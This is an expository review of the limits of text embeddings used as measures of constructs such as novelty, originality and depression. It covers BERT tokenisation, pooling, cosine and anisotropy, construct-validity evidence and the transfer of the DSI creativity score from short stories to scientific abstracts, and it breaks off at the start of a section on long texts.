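# Validity limits of text embeddings used as measures: specialist vocabulary, text length and unfamiliar text

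## How a text becomes a vector and a vector becomes a score

A text embedding is a list of numbers, or vector, that a language model computes for a word, a sentence or a whole document. Engineers developed embeddings for tasks like search and document sorting, where it helps if texts about similar things get similar numbers. Social scientists have since used them for measurement, reporting the distance between two vectors as the novelty of a research paper or the originality of a short story. Some psychologists use vectors to score how depressed a person is from a few written sentences.

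Novelty, originality and depression are constructs, meaning properties that researchers want to measure but can't observe directly. A score has construct validity to the degree that it reflects the intended construct and not something else. Calculating a score from embeddings doesn't guarantee this. Li, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Presumption*, describe a habit of taking a convenient geometric property and renaming it as the construct. Plisiecki (2026), in *The Prediction-Measurement Gap*, attributes part of the problem to developers tuning and evaluating models on prediction and retrieval. A model can excel at both and still be a poor scientific instrument.

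### One sentence, step by step

Culbert, Kenett and Mayr (2025), in *Investigating the originality of scientific papers across time and domain*, print the intermediate steps for one real sentence, the title of a paper on French woodland. The title reports that forest fragments surrounded by meadows "retain a richer epiphyte lichen flora" (epiphytes grow on other plants, here trees). They use the language model BERT, which Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built at Google.

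The tokeniser first cuts the title into units called tokens, which come from a fixed vocabulary. BERT's vocabulary has 30,000 entries. Frequent words have their own entries, and the tokeniser assembles everything else from fragments. "Forest" and "meadows" stay whole, but "richer" becomes "rich" and "er", "lichen" becomes "l", "iche" and "n", and "epiphyte" breaks into four pieces. The 17-word title comes to 26 tokens, including one marker that opens the text and another that closes it. The model receives only each token's number in the vocabulary (3304 for "forest"; 181, 26312 and 1179 for the pieces of "lichen").

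The model then looks up a starting vector for each token and adds a second vector that encodes the token's position in the text. The starting vector for the piece "iche" is the same in any text. The model then passes the vectors through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every token's vector as a weighted mixture drawing on all the other tokens in the input. In the standard example, given in *Divergent semantic integration (DSI)* (Johnson, Kaufman and colleagues, 2022), BERT produces one vector for "bank" in a sentence about a river and a different one in a sentence about a robbery.

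The smaller version of BERT has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and the larger has 24 layers and vectors of 1,024 numbers. After its sixth layer, the larger version represents the lichen title as 26 vectors, the first of which begins 0.2561, 0.0798, 0.0367. None of these numbers has a meaning that a person could name, and only comparisons between vectors are informative.

Every layer yields a full set of vectors, so the user has to choose which to use. Devlin and colleagues tested several options on finding names in text. Accuracy (an F1 score out of 100) was 91.0 with the starting vectors, 94.9 with the last layer, 95.6 with the one before it and 96.1 with the last four joined together. An engineer can use whichever option scores best on the task. Choosing is harder for measurement, because different depths mix spelling, grammar and meaning in different proportions, and Plisiecki asks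 what would justify treating any one of them as the right place to measure. Johnson and colleagues settled on layers 6 and 7 partly because the early-to-middle layers correlated best with human ratings of creativity. That is a sensible way to choose, but the choice then depends on the particular stories the raters judged.

Many scores need one vector for the whole text, and reducing the 26 token vectors to one is called pooling. Reimers and Gurevych (2019), in *Sentence-BERT*, compare three methods: keeping only the vector of the opening marker, averaging all the token vectors, or taking the largest value in each position. Averaging is their default and the usual choice elsewhere. It gives equal weight to each token rather than each word, so "epiphyte" counts four times as much as "forest" in the lichen title.

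The last step compares two vectors $u$ and $v$, usually by the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|}$$

Cosine similarity multiplies two vectors entry by entry, adds up the products, and divides the sum by the product of the vectors' lengths. The result is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles, and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions. Cosine distance is one minus cosine similarity.

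### Training data, and two kinds of model

BERT is a masked language model. Its developers hid 15% of the tokens in a passage and trained the model to predict them. They also trained it to tell whether one passage followed another in the original document. The training text was a collection of books (800 million words) and the prose of English Wikipedia (2.5 billion words), without its lists, tables and headers.

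SciBERT has the same design as the smaller BERT model but was trained on different text. Beltagy, Lo and Cohan (2019) used the full text of 1.14 million papers, 82% of them biomedical and 18% from computer science. The corpus has about 3.17 billion tokens, close to BERT's total. They also built a new vocabulary from the papers. Like BERT's, it has about 30,000 entries, but only 42% of its tokens overlap with BERT's. The corpus description lists no physics, economics or education research, so the model covers less of science than its name suggests.

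Neither training procedure rewards the model for giving similar texts nearby vectors. Devlin and colleagues warn that the opening marker's vector is not a meaningful summary of a sentence without further training. A sentence encoder is a model that has had such training. Reimers and Gurevych used about a million labelled sentence pairs. They ran the two sentences of each pair through identical copies of BERT, pooled each sentence's output into one vector, and trained the network to classify the pair from these vectors as contradiction, entailment or neither.

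How closely cosines between sentence vectors match human ratings of similarity depends heavily on how the vectors are made. The figures here are rank correlations between the two, averaged over seven datasets. The vector for plain BERT's opening marker reached 0.29, and the average of plain BERT's token vectors reached 0.55. GloVe, an older method with one fixed vector per word, reached 0.61. The sentence encoder built from the smaller BERT reached 0.75.

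Most current embedding models descend from this idea. According to *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026), developers typically train them contrastively, pulling the vectors of similar texts together and pushing those of dissimilar texts apart, and now do this with both BERT-like models and text-generating large language models. What counts as "similar" depends on the training pairs. SPECTER2, a popular encoder for scientific papers, learns similarity from citations, so closeness between its vectors partly reflects similar citations.

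### Three ways of making a score

One way to turn vectors into a score is to measure the distance between texts. *How Proposal Novelty, Topical Diversity, and Theory-Practice Balance Shape Scholarly Outcomes* (2026) scores the novelty of education research proposals funded by the US National Science Foundation. It uses SciBERT vectors of titles and abstracts, and a proposal's score is one minus its average cosine similarity to all earlier proposals in the same division.

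Such a score depends on the comparison set as much as on the text. *Research Novelty in Information Systems Journals After ChatGPT* (2026) uses only the ten nearest articles from the previous two years. As journals publish more, the nearest ten get closer even if nobody has become less original. The study standardises scores within each year to remove this effect, so the scores can no longer show whether novelty as a whole rose or fell.

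A second kind of score measures spread within a single text, so it needs no other text for comparison. Johnson and colleagues devised one such score, Divergent Semantic Integration (DSI), to measure the creativity of short stories. DSI is the average cosine distance between all the word vectors in a text, calculated without pooling them. The idea is that a story about a grandmother posting a letter to her family uses words that often appear together, while a story about a grandmother sending a digital letter to aliens to prevent a war uses words that rarely do.

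Culbert and colleagues applied DSI to 51,200 scientific abstracts with their titles, using a formula that compares sentences instead of words as the original does. The lichen paper scored 0.563 with BERT and 0.630 with SciBERT. Because the text was the same, a DSI value can only be interpreted relative to the model that produced it.

There are several ways to measure spread. *Generalization and the Rise of System-level Creativity in Science* (2025) takes the average distance from each word to the centre of its paper. It uses word vectors retrained on the preceding years of literature, so that a combination counts as unusual by the standards of its own time. Spread can also be measured across a set of documents. *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024) measures the "diameter" of a sample of papers in SPECTER2's space and finds it 4.63% smaller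 for research that uses AI than for research that doesn't.

The third kind of score is a position along a line between anchor words. *Semantic projection* (2018) ordered animals by size along the line from "small" to "big", and by danger along the line from "safe" to "dangerous". In sociology, *The Geometry of Culture* (2018) did something similar for social class with pairs such as "rich" and "poor". A recent use in psychology comes from Luongo, Marocco and Milano (2026), in *Measuring Psychological States Through Semantic Projection*, who placed people's written answers about their mood between anchors such as "happy" and "sad". They average the vectors of the positive anchors, subtract the average of the negative ones to get an axis $a$, and score a text with vector $x$ as

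$$\text{score}(x) = \frac{x \cdot a}{\|a\|}$$

With a sentence encoder, the anchors can be whole questionnaire items, such as "I felt depressed". With older word vectors, the text vector is an average over words. *Measuring Psychological Constructs from Social Media Text* (2026) explains that words without a vector still count in the denominator of this average but add no direction, so a post full of unknown words ends up closer to the neutral point. Someone in real distress who writes in unusual slang could therefore score as only slightly distressed.

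### Anisotropy

All three kinds of score depend on the angles between vectors, and in many models those angles are surprisingly small. The vectors crowd around a common direction, a property called anisotropy, so even unrelated texts look similar. Ethayarajh (2019), in *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?*, measured anisotropy by the average cosine between randomly chosen words, which would be 0 if the vectors pointed evenly in all directions. The average was above 0 in almost every layer of BERT and two other models.

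A component shared by every text in a collection can raise the cosine between two texts that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose two texts have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 is common to the whole collection. Their dot product is 9 and each has length $\sqrt{10}$, so their cosine is 0.9. Removing the first component leaves (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a cosine of 0.

A third text, (3, −1, 0), is the exact opposite of the first except in the shared part, and the cosine between them is still 0.8. So the whole range from "opposite" to "identical" fits between 0.8 and 1.

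If the shared part were equally large in every text, it would compress the range of scores without changing their ranking. When its size varies, the ranking can change. For example, changing the first text's vector to (6, 1, 0) increases only the shared component, but it raises the cosine with (3, 0, 1) from 0.9 to 0.94, so the text's novelty score falls. Any property that increases the shared component has this effect, whether or not it is related to the construct. A property that changes a score but is not the construct is a nuisance variable.

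The usual correction works as in the toy example. In *All-but-the-Top*, Mu and Viswanath (2017) subtract the mean vector of the whole collection, then remove a few dominant directions. They developed this procedure on word vectors of the older, fixed kind. For a large collection of texts like those above, where the other components average to zero, the mean would be (3, 0, 0). In *Beyond coauthorship* (2026), a correction of this type lowered the median cosine between two transport research papers from 0.833 to −0.010.

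Contrastive training also helps because it spreads the vectors out, so *Anisotropy Decides Cosine vs. Rank Metrics for Text Embeddings* (2026) tests contrastively trained encoders alongside plain base models. But spreading vectors more evenly doesn't necessarily improve every task, and *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings* (2025) gives clustering as an example. Correcting for anisotropy is therefore one more choice to check against the construct.

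### Trained on, validated on

One limit on an embedding score comes from the kinds of text in the model's training data. Reimers and Gurevych tested a sentence encoder on pairs of arguments from online debates about gun control, gay marriage and the death penalty. When the training data included pairs from all three topics, the encoder's cosine similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.74. When they trained on two topics and tested on the third, the correlation was 0.51.

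The other limit is the score's validated range, meaning the kinds and lengths of text on which someone has compared the score with independent evidence of the construct, such as expert ratings. Luongo and colleagues compared their mood scores with clinical questionnaires, for answers to a direct question about the past two weeks. That comparison doesn't cover diaries or tweets, even if the encoder's training data included many of them.

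A text can be close to the model's training data without being close to the texts used to validate the score, and vice versa. Replacing BERT with SciBERT brings scientific abstracts closer to the training data, but DSI was still validated on stories, which in the first study ran from 16 to 104 words.

Researchers often take a score used on one kind of text and apply it to another, usually because the second kind is the one they care about. A score that tracked its construct on the old texts may not do so on the new ones if they contain words the tokeniser splits, are much longer, belong to a kind that is rare in the model's training data, or come out of a database with damaged formatting.

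## Construct validity, and why an embedding score cannot establish its own

A researcher has to decide what it means for a score to track its construct before asking whether it still does so on new texts. Psychologists and education researchers disagreed about this for about a century. Shepard (2016) starts from the definition in the American professional standards for testing, where validity is "the degree to which evidence and theory support the interpretations of test scores" for a proposed use. Validity therefore depends on how a score is interpreted and used, so the same novelty score could be valid for comparing ecology papers with one another but invalid for comparing ecology papers with law papers. Older theories assigned different types of validity to different types of test. Reforms that began in the 1970s replaced these types with a single concept of validity and several kinds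 of evidence for it.

### Kinds of evidence

Suppose a researcher wants to measure how new the ideas in ecology papers are. A sentence encoder turns each abstract into a vector, and the score is one minus the abstract's average cosine similarity to the ecology abstracts from the previous five years.

Reliability is the extent to which a measurement stays the same when the construct does. Jacobs and Wallach (2019), in *Measurement and Fairness*, give the example of a New York teacher whom a statistical model rated 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next. An encoder returns the same vector for the same abstract every time, so the useful check for the novelty score is to vary choices that shouldn't matter, such as the pooling rule or which of two similar encoders is used. Li and colleagues recommend judging the results by absolute agreement (an intraclass correlation). If a second encoder scored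 every paper exactly 0.07 higher, the ordinary correlation would still be 1 and would not reveal the shift.

A reliable score can still be consistently wrong. *Reproducibility is not construct validity* (2026) raises this problem for language models that label attitudes in text, where validation typically goes no further than checking agreement with human coders.

Content validity is the degree to which a score covers the whole construct and nothing else. An ecology paper can be novel because of its method, its question or its result. A paper that overturns an accepted finding in standard vocabulary may have an ordinary-looking abstract, and the score would not reflect its novelty. Jacobs and Wallach add that people understand some constructs in conflicting ways, in which case the researcher should at least state which understanding the score is meant to measure.

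Convergent validity is agreement with an independent measure of the same construct, such as ratings by ecologists. The raters' inconsistency limits this agreement. If their ratings have a reliability of 0.6, even a perfect score would correlate with them at only about $\sqrt{0.6}$, or 0.77. The other measure also needs evidence that it is valid. Two cosine-based novelty scores may agree because both respond to topic. Jacobs and Wallach warn that comparisons with poorly validated measures create a false sense of security.

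Discriminant validity is the absence of relationships that shouldn't be there. If an abstract's subfield predicts its score almost perfectly, the score is measuring subfield. But the right correlation isn't always zero, because papers in a young subfield may really be newer on average. Jacobs and Wallach describe a case from American healthcare where this kind of check mattered. Hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest needs, but the software predicted costs instead. Black and white patients with similar needs had very different past costs, partly because their access to care differed. Only 18% of the patients one model selected for extra help were Black.

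Incremental validity is what the score adds once the nuisance variables are known. Let $L$ be an ecologist's rating of a paper, $\hat{C}$ its novelty score, and $Z_1, Z_2, \ldots$ its topic, length, year and so on. The researcher fits

$$L = \alpha + \beta\,\hat{C} + \sum_k \delta_k Z_k + u$$

where $u$ is the error, and compares it with the same model without $\hat{C}$. The score has incremental validity if $\beta$ is clearly positive and including the score improves predictions for papers outside the sample.

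Known-groups validity is the ability to separate texts that experts have already sorted. The novelty score should rank papers that introduced a now-standard field method above straightforward replications. Predictive validity is a relationship with outcomes that the construct should affect, such as whether researchers in other fields later take up a paper's ideas. Li and colleagues suggest adding an outcome that the construct should *not* affect. Here, that could be the weekday of publication. If the novelty score predicted the weekday, that would suggest something odd in the data.

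Li and colleagues coded 17 influential language-processing papers from 2020 to 2025 for these kinds of evidence. Eleven reported proper reliability checks, but only one fully established convergent validity, one predictive validity, and none discriminant validity. They call for independent double-coding in future work. Several of the 17 papers present collections of texts that people labelled by hand, so the counts describe measurement in the field generally more than embedding distances.

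### The non-identification argument

Li and colleagues also make a theoretical claim, which is that training an encoder on unlabelled text can't guarantee that it isolates a construct. The argument has three premises:

1. A text comes from a construct $c$ (a single number, here novelty) and a list of nuisance variables $\mathbf{z}$, such as topic, length and style.
2. The encoder learns from the texts alone. Nobody supplies labels for $c$, so training can only favour models that make the observed texts probable.
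3. Across texts, the construct and the nuisance variables are independent, and each follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1.

Under the third premise, the texts form a round cloud in the space of $c$ and $\mathbf{z}$, and a round cloud looks the same after any rotation. Let $\mathbf{h}$ be the list of all the factors behind a text, and $G$ the process that turns them into the text. Now rotate the factors with a matrix $R$, giving $\mathbf{h}' = R\mathbf{h}$, and define a new process $G'$ that first undoes the rotation and then applies $G$. The two versions produce identical texts:

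$$G'(\mathbf{h}') = G(R^\top R\,\mathbf{h}) = G(\mathbf{h})$$

The rotated factors are also exactly as probable as the originals. Training therefore has no reason to prefer one version over the other.

With only two factors, novelty $c$ and topic $z$, a rotation by 45 degrees gives

$$a = \frac{c+z}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad b = \frac{c-z}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Novelty and topic again follow independent bell curves. A researcher who treats axis $a$ as novelty would give a score of 1.41 both to a paper with novelty 2 and topic 0 and to one with novelty 0 and topic 2.

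Li and colleagues overstate the problem when they conclude that the construct is "inextricably mixed" with the nuisance variables. Rotation doesn't destroy any information. Here $c = (a+b)/\sqrt{2}$, and a researcher with some papers of known novelty could find that direction. Identifying which direction represents novelty requires information beyond the texts and their embeddings, so an embedding score can't establish its own validity.

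The result comes from a broader theorem by Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*. They proved that for any set of independent factors there are infinitely many ways to mix them all together without changing the distribution of the data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) notes that this holds even with unlimited data. Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets. Random seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they could not identify the models that separated the factors well without labels. But they point out that the theorem covers arbitrary data, and that real data may have structure a suitable method could exploit.

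### What cosine does with the two parts

The rotation argument applies to scores that read a value off one axis. It doesn't apply to cosine similarity, because rotating two vectors together leaves the angle between them unchanged. For cosine, Li and colleagues have a separate argument that works even with a perfect encoder. Suppose the vector for each text $i$ has one block for the construct, $\mathbf{c}_i$, and another for the nuisance variables, $\mathbf{z}_i$, with no mixing at all. Then

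$$\text{cosine of texts 1 and 2} = \frac{\mathbf{c}_1\cdot\mathbf{c}_2}{\ell_1\ell_2} + \frac{\mathbf{z}_1\cdot\mathbf{z}_2}{\ell_1\ell_2}$$

where $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ are the lengths of the two full vectors. The nuisance variables have a term of their own and also lengthen the vectors, so if their part is much larger than the construct part it decides the result.

Suppose two papers have the vectors (3, 1, 0) and (3, 0, 1), where the 3 represents their shared topic and the other two numbers represent each paper's ideas. Their cosine similarity is 0.9, so the cosine distance between them is only 0.1. All of that similarity comes from the topic, because the ideas are at right angles.

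Two papers with identical ideas and unrelated topics could be represented as (3, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 3, 1, 0), where the first two numbers are topic and the last two are ideas. Their cosine similarity is 0.1, so their cosine distance is 0.9. A score built on this distance would rate an old idea in a new topic as far more novel than a new idea in an old topic. Straight-line distance has a related weakness. It adds the squared differences in topic and ideas, so a large total could come from either or both.

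The choice of cosine as the measure also needs justification. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, showed that for some linear models the cosine between learned vectors is arbitrary, because different cosines are compatible with the same predictions. Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, demonstrated the same thing in small neural networks by stretching the vectors inside a trained network and adjusting the next layer to compensate. In a network that recognises handwritten digits, every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine between two inputs changed by 0.13 on average, and roughly two of each input's ten nearest neighbours changed.

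*In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that the problem comes from a mismatch between training and use. If developers scale all vectors to length 1 during training, this freedom disappears and cosine is well defined. The reply seems right for sentence encoders trained this way. The problem is more likely to affect averaged BERT vectors, because BERT's training never involved the cosine between two texts. Even a well-defined cosine can be a poor measure of novelty.

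### How well the premises hold

Real texts don't form a round cloud. Topics come in clumps, and novelty probably varies with topic and year. This matters for the rotation proof because a classical statistical technique can recover factors that are independent, don't follow bell curves and mix linearly. The theorem by Locatello and colleagues doesn't need bell curves, but it does assume independence. Contrastive training pushes vectors towards a round cloud, according to a derivation in *Inference via Interpolation* (2024). But the premise is about the factors behind the texts, and a round cloud of output vectors doesn't make those factors independent.

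The premise that the encoder learns without supervision fits BERT better than a sentence encoder, because a sentence encoder learns from pairs that carry information about what should count as similar. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process*, proved that under certain assumptions contrastive training recovers the factors behind the data up to a rotation and a change of scale, neither of which changes cosines. *InfoNCE* (2024) extends this to pairs that agree more closely on some factors than on others. In that case, the remaining rotation mixes only factors on which the pairs agree equally closely. So if developers trained an encoder on pairs of papers with matching novelty and unrelated topics, the theory suggests that it would separate novelty from topic.

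Developers don't usually have such pairs. In SPECTER2's citation data, for example, linked papers usually share a topic but differ in novelty. Training on these links mostly teaches the encoder to represent topic, and the encoder may discard some of the differences needed to score novelty.

Another objection is that a score can be useful without recovering the construct exactly. In the two-factor example, a score that is off by an angle $\theta$ correlates with true novelty at $\cos\theta$. That is 0.71 at 45 degrees but 0.94 at 20 degrees, and most researchers would accept 0.94. Li and colleagues answer that a correlation of 0.7 with human labels can come entirely from a nuisance variable. Their example is a toxicity classifier that agrees with human raters because both treat African American English as toxic.

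Both points are correct, and which one matters depends on the texts. If young subfields produce most of the novel papers in a sample, a score that only tracks subfield will correlate with expert ratings of novelty. That correlation disappears within a single subfield.

An embedding score isn't necessarily badly mixed, but nothing in the training rules this out, so the amount of mixing has to be measured. In *The Medium Is Not the Message*, Fan, Tian and colleagues (2025) measured it for language and source. They found, for example, that the vectors for Swiss court summaries varied most along a direction that separated German from French almost exactly. They then removed everything that a linear classifier could use to identify the language, while changing the vectors as little as possible. In one multilingual test, the share of documents whose nearest neighbour was the matching document in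 another language rose from 18% to 83%.

The correction covers only nuisance variables that the researcher knows about and has labels for. It can also remove part of the construct. For example, if one journal publishes most of the novel papers, removing information about the journal also removes some information about novelty. *When Does Label-Free Deconfounding of Document Embeddings Work?* (Kiepura, Ash and colleagues, 2026) tests methods that need no labels, such as removing the direction of greatest variation or treating automatically found clusters as if they were languages or sources. On two collections of Swiss legal texts in three languages, the clusters worked as well as the true language labels. On summaries of US Supreme Court cases from three publishers, they removed less of the source information than the true labels did, although the matching of summaries was nearly as good.

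In their main tests, comparisons between texts improved even though language or source remained detectable in the vectors. Recovering topic from an embedding with a classifier therefore doesn't prove that topic distorts a particular score, so the researcher has to test the score itself.

### The Construct Validity Protocol

Li and colleagues propose a procedure for doing this. Before any modelling, the researcher draws up a concept map that defines the construct and lists the nuisance variables. For the ecology score, the list would include subfield vocabulary, length, journal and year. The researcher also collects exemplar texts that experts agree are high, low or borderline. A borderline case might be a known method applied to a new species. Once the exemplars are scored, experts check whether the ranking is plausible and which cues seem to drive it.

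Next, the researcher designs the score and tries to limit nuisance effects. They can keep only the relevant passages of each text, replace names with placeholders, or remove nuisance directions from the vectors, as Fan and colleagues do. Finally, the researcher reports the evidence on "validity cards", which cover reliability, convergent validity, discriminant and incremental validity (on a single card), known groups, and prediction. Li and colleagues treat reliability and the discriminant-incremental card as the minimum.

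They illustrate these two cards with gratitude in GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments that people labelled by emotion. Their score is the probability of gratitude that a classifier predicts from sentence embeddings. Across eight variants of the pipeline, agreement was 0.85, which counts as good. Length and punctuation explained only 2% of the variation in the score, but "topic" explained 78%. Adding the score to the nuisance variables still improved prediction of the human labels from 0.966 to 0.983, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

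The 78% is hard to interpret because the topic variables come from word counts, and people mostly express gratitude with the word "thanks", so the supposed nuisance includes the construct. A novelty score would have the same problem, because new ideas often come with new words. Researchers have to use the concept map to decide whether vocabulary is a nuisance or part of the construct, because the statistics can't show which it is. This example is also easier than most, since the classifier was trained on gratitude labels and an unsupervised distance uses no labels.

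### Subtracting a neutralised rewrite

Their most original proposal is what they call counterfactual neutralisation. A language model rewrites each text to remove the construct and keep everything else. For the ecology score it would remove the claims of novelty and leave the topic alone. The researcher scores both versions and subtracts:

$$\hat{C} = f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{obs}}) - f(\mathbf{e}_{\text{base}})$$

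Here $\mathbf{e}_{\text{obs}}$ is the vector of the original text and $\mathbf{e}_{\text{base}}$ is the vector of the rewrite. The hope is that the nuisance contribution is equal in both vectors and cancels.

Subtracting the score of a rewritten text doesn't fully remove the nuisance part from a cosine distance, because cosine divides by the vector's length, which depends on that part. Suppose earlier papers on a topic all point along the first axis, and a new paper has the vector (3, 1), where the 1 is its new idea. Its cosine distance from the earlier papers is 0.05. A rewrite that removes only the new idea, (3, 0), has a distance of 0, so the score after subtraction is still 0.05. A paper with the same new idea but a smaller topic component, (1, 1), scores 0.29 after the same subtraction, nearly six times as much, although the two papers are equally novel.

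The rewriting model also makes errors. *RATE* (2024) describes some from a study of reward models, which score chatbot answers. The rewriting model often answered texts phrased as questions instead of rewriting them. When asked to change the sentiment of a neutral question about folding clothes, it produced phrases like "annoyingly the same size". A rewrite that drops the novelty claims will also often be shorter, and *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (2026) discusses how length alone can change a cosine similarity.

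*RATE* corrects for the model's habits by comparing the rewrite with a rewrite of that rewrite, so that both texts carry them. This is reasonable for sentiment, which a model can put back. It would work less well for novelty, because a model given only the neutralised abstract would have to invent a new idea. Li and colleagues don't test neutralisation in their worked example, so its benefit for constructs like novelty is still unknown.

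### The prediction-measurement gap

Plisiecki approaches the problem from the design of the models. A model built for prediction can exploit any signal that helps, including punctuation or how common a word is. A measuring instrument should respond to the meaning and ignore the rest. Plisiecki proposes four requirements:

- Distances and directions should behave stably under simple operations, such as cosine computed on different subsamples of the texts.
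- A researcher should be able to trace a direction back to language. If several people look at the words or texts nearest to a direction, they should agree on what it represents.
- The vectors should respond to meaning more than to surface form. One test compares the similarity of texts that differ in wording but mean the same with the similarity of texts that look alike but mean different things.
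- Where possible, similarities should match how people organise concepts, though not at the expense of reliability.

Plisiecki finds static word vectors, such as GloVe's, unusually good by these standards. A researcher can list the nearest neighbours of any direction and read them. Each word is one unit, so casing, punctuation and word fragments interfere less, and simple corrections often fix the crowding of the vectors. BERT's context-dependent vectors capture more, but they also mix in grammar and surface cues. However, static vectors average a word's senses together, and their nearest neighbours can change with the training settings.

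The case for static vectors is conceptual, and Plisiecki reports no experiment comparing static and contextual models as instruments. The sentence-similarity results from Reimers and Gurevych give it only partial support, since GloVe did better than plain BERT but worse than the sentence encoder. Static vectors are also less suited to constructs that depend on how words combine. Their average is the same for "wolves limit deer" and "deer limit wolves", so it would miss a paper whose novelty was to reverse an accepted relationship. Static vectors are easier to inspect, which helps a researcher notice an invalid score but doesn't make the score valid.

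Žliobaitė (2026), in *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, shows that accuracy isn't enough even for a physical quantity. Two thermometers with learned calibrations could each pass the usual accuracy tests but disagree by an amount that depends on the temperature, which an engineer would call a failure of measurement. Žliobaitė calls the missing property measurement stability, meaning that different, equally legitimate ways of training the instrument should give the same readings.

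To test it, Žliobaitė trained two linear models to infer air temperature from partly different sets of sensors, then evaluated them on a later period. The models had similar errors and calibration, and degraded similarly as noise increased. Yet the gap between their readings changed systematically with the temperature. The experiment shows that standard tests can miss such a disagreement, but it doesn't estimate how often one occurs, because Žliobaitė chose the sensor sets for the demonstration.

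The ecology researcher could run the same check by scoring the papers with several reasonable encoders and looking for disagreements that depend on subfield or on the score itself. A systematic disagreement would mean that the choice of encoder partly determines which papers count as novel. Agreement would be weaker evidence, because encoders trained on similar pairs could all be measuring topic instead of novelty. An ordinary thermometer can check a temperature reading, but the closest equivalent for novelty is a panel of ecologists reading the papers.

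## The validated range: an originality score moved from short stories to scientific abstracts

Johnson and colleagues ran nine studies of DSI, a score that measures the spread of ideas in a story, using 27 writing prompts and more than 3,500 short narratives. In eight of the studies, they compared DSI with human ratings, and these comparisons set the score's validated range. That range depends on the kind and length of the texts, who wrote them, what instructions the writers had and what the raters judged, because agreement between DSI and the ratings can change with any of these.

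Culbert and colleagues went outside this range when they used DSI to score the originality of scientific abstracts. The results are hard to interpret because nobody has rated those abstracts for originality.

### The original formula and its variants

To score a story, Johnson and colleagues split it into sentences and run each one separately through the larger BERT model, so a word's vector reflects its own sentence and not the rest of the story. They keep each word's vectors from layers 6 and 7 without adding or averaging them. A story of $N$ words therefore has $2N$ vectors, and DSI is the average cosine distance over all pairs of them:

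$$\text{DSI} = \frac{1}{N(2N-1)}\sum_{i<j}\bigl(1-\cos(w_i,w_j)\bigr)$$

A 60-word story has 7,140 pairs. Common words and punctuation stay in the text, because BERT uses them as context.

Other researchers have used the same name for different calculations. According to its methods section, *Divergent creativity in humans and large language models* removes common words and punctuation, then compares only successive words. That makes word order matter much more. Suppose a text has four words about the sea and four about banking, with a distance of 0 within each theme and 1 between them. The average over all pairs is 0.57 in any order. The average over successive pairs is 0.14 if the sea words all come first, but 1 if the two themes alternate. Evidence for one version therefore doesn't necessarily support the other.

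### How well DSI agrees with human raters

In the first study, 179 students each wrote a story of about five sentences containing the words "stamp", "letter" and "send". The stories averaged 60 words. Five trained undergraduates rated the stories' creativity from 1 to 5. DSI correlated with the average rating at 0.77, compared with 0.54 for a combined score from five older models that use one fixed vector per word. A single rater correlated with the average at 0.84, but that figure is slightly inflated because each rater's scores are part of the average.

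Johnson and colleagues also tested whether DSI helped explain ratings beyond what simpler measures could. Six simple measures, including word count, word frequency and readability, explained 53% of the variation in ratings, and adding DSI raised this to 66%. With DSI included, longer stories still got higher ratings.

The second study repeated the same prompt with 153 online workers, and the correlation was 0.61. Each person wrote seven stories, and a statistical model estimated what a writer's seven DSI scores had in common and what the ratings of those stories had in common. The correlation between these two estimates was 0.85. Its square, 0.72, is the source of the often-quoted figure that DSI explains 72% of the variation in creativity ratings, so that figure doesn't describe single stories.

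*Creativity supports learning through associative thinking* cites the 72% figure for a use of DSI well inside the validated range. Its participants wrote three five-sentence stories from nearly the same prompts as the second study. For single stories on those prompts, DSI had explained 29% to 37% of the variation in ratings.

Agreement varied a lot across the other studies, as these correlations between DSI and the average human rating show:

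| Writing task | Average length (words) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Story from "stamp", "letter", "send" (students) | 60 | 0.77 |
| Stories from seven three-word prompts (online workers) | 67–74 | 0.47–0.61 |
| Stories from four sets of three photographs | 52–65 | 0.37–0.73 |
| Outlines of story ideas, ten prompts | 39–45 | 0.36–0.59 |
| "Stamp", "letter", "send": White native speakers of English | 80 | 0.66 |
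| "Stamp", "letter", "send": Hispanic second-language speakers | 92 | 0.52 |
| Stories titled "Frame" or "Glow" | 156–158 | 0.49–0.52 |
| Stories titled "Execution" or "2305" | 194 | 0.43–0.50 |
| Stories about a character with a superpower, two samples | 443 and 476 | 0.35 and 0.09 |

The prompt affects the correlation even when story length stays the same. Two of the photograph sets produced stories averaging 52 words, but the correlation was 0.73 for one and 0.37 for the other. But the weakest results come from the longest stories, and the 95% interval for the last one, −0.09 to 0.25, includes zero. Noisy ratings don't explain these weak results, because individual raters' scores for the superpower stories correlated with the average rating at 0.83 and 0.77.

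In most of the studies, the raters judged creativity in general, but for the first superpower sample they followed a rubric for originality, meaning how much the plot differed from other stories. Culbert and colleagues want DSI to measure originality in abstracts, so this sample is the closest existing test, and it gave one of the lowest correlations in the table. Those stories were also the second longest, so it isn't clear whether their length or the originality rubric lowered the agreement.

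### Stable scores on long texts

Johnson and colleagues considered two explanations for the weaker agreement on long stories. Length may distort the calculation, or raters of longer stories may give more weight to qualities DSI does not measure, such as voice, imagery and character. Their fifth study tested the first explanation.

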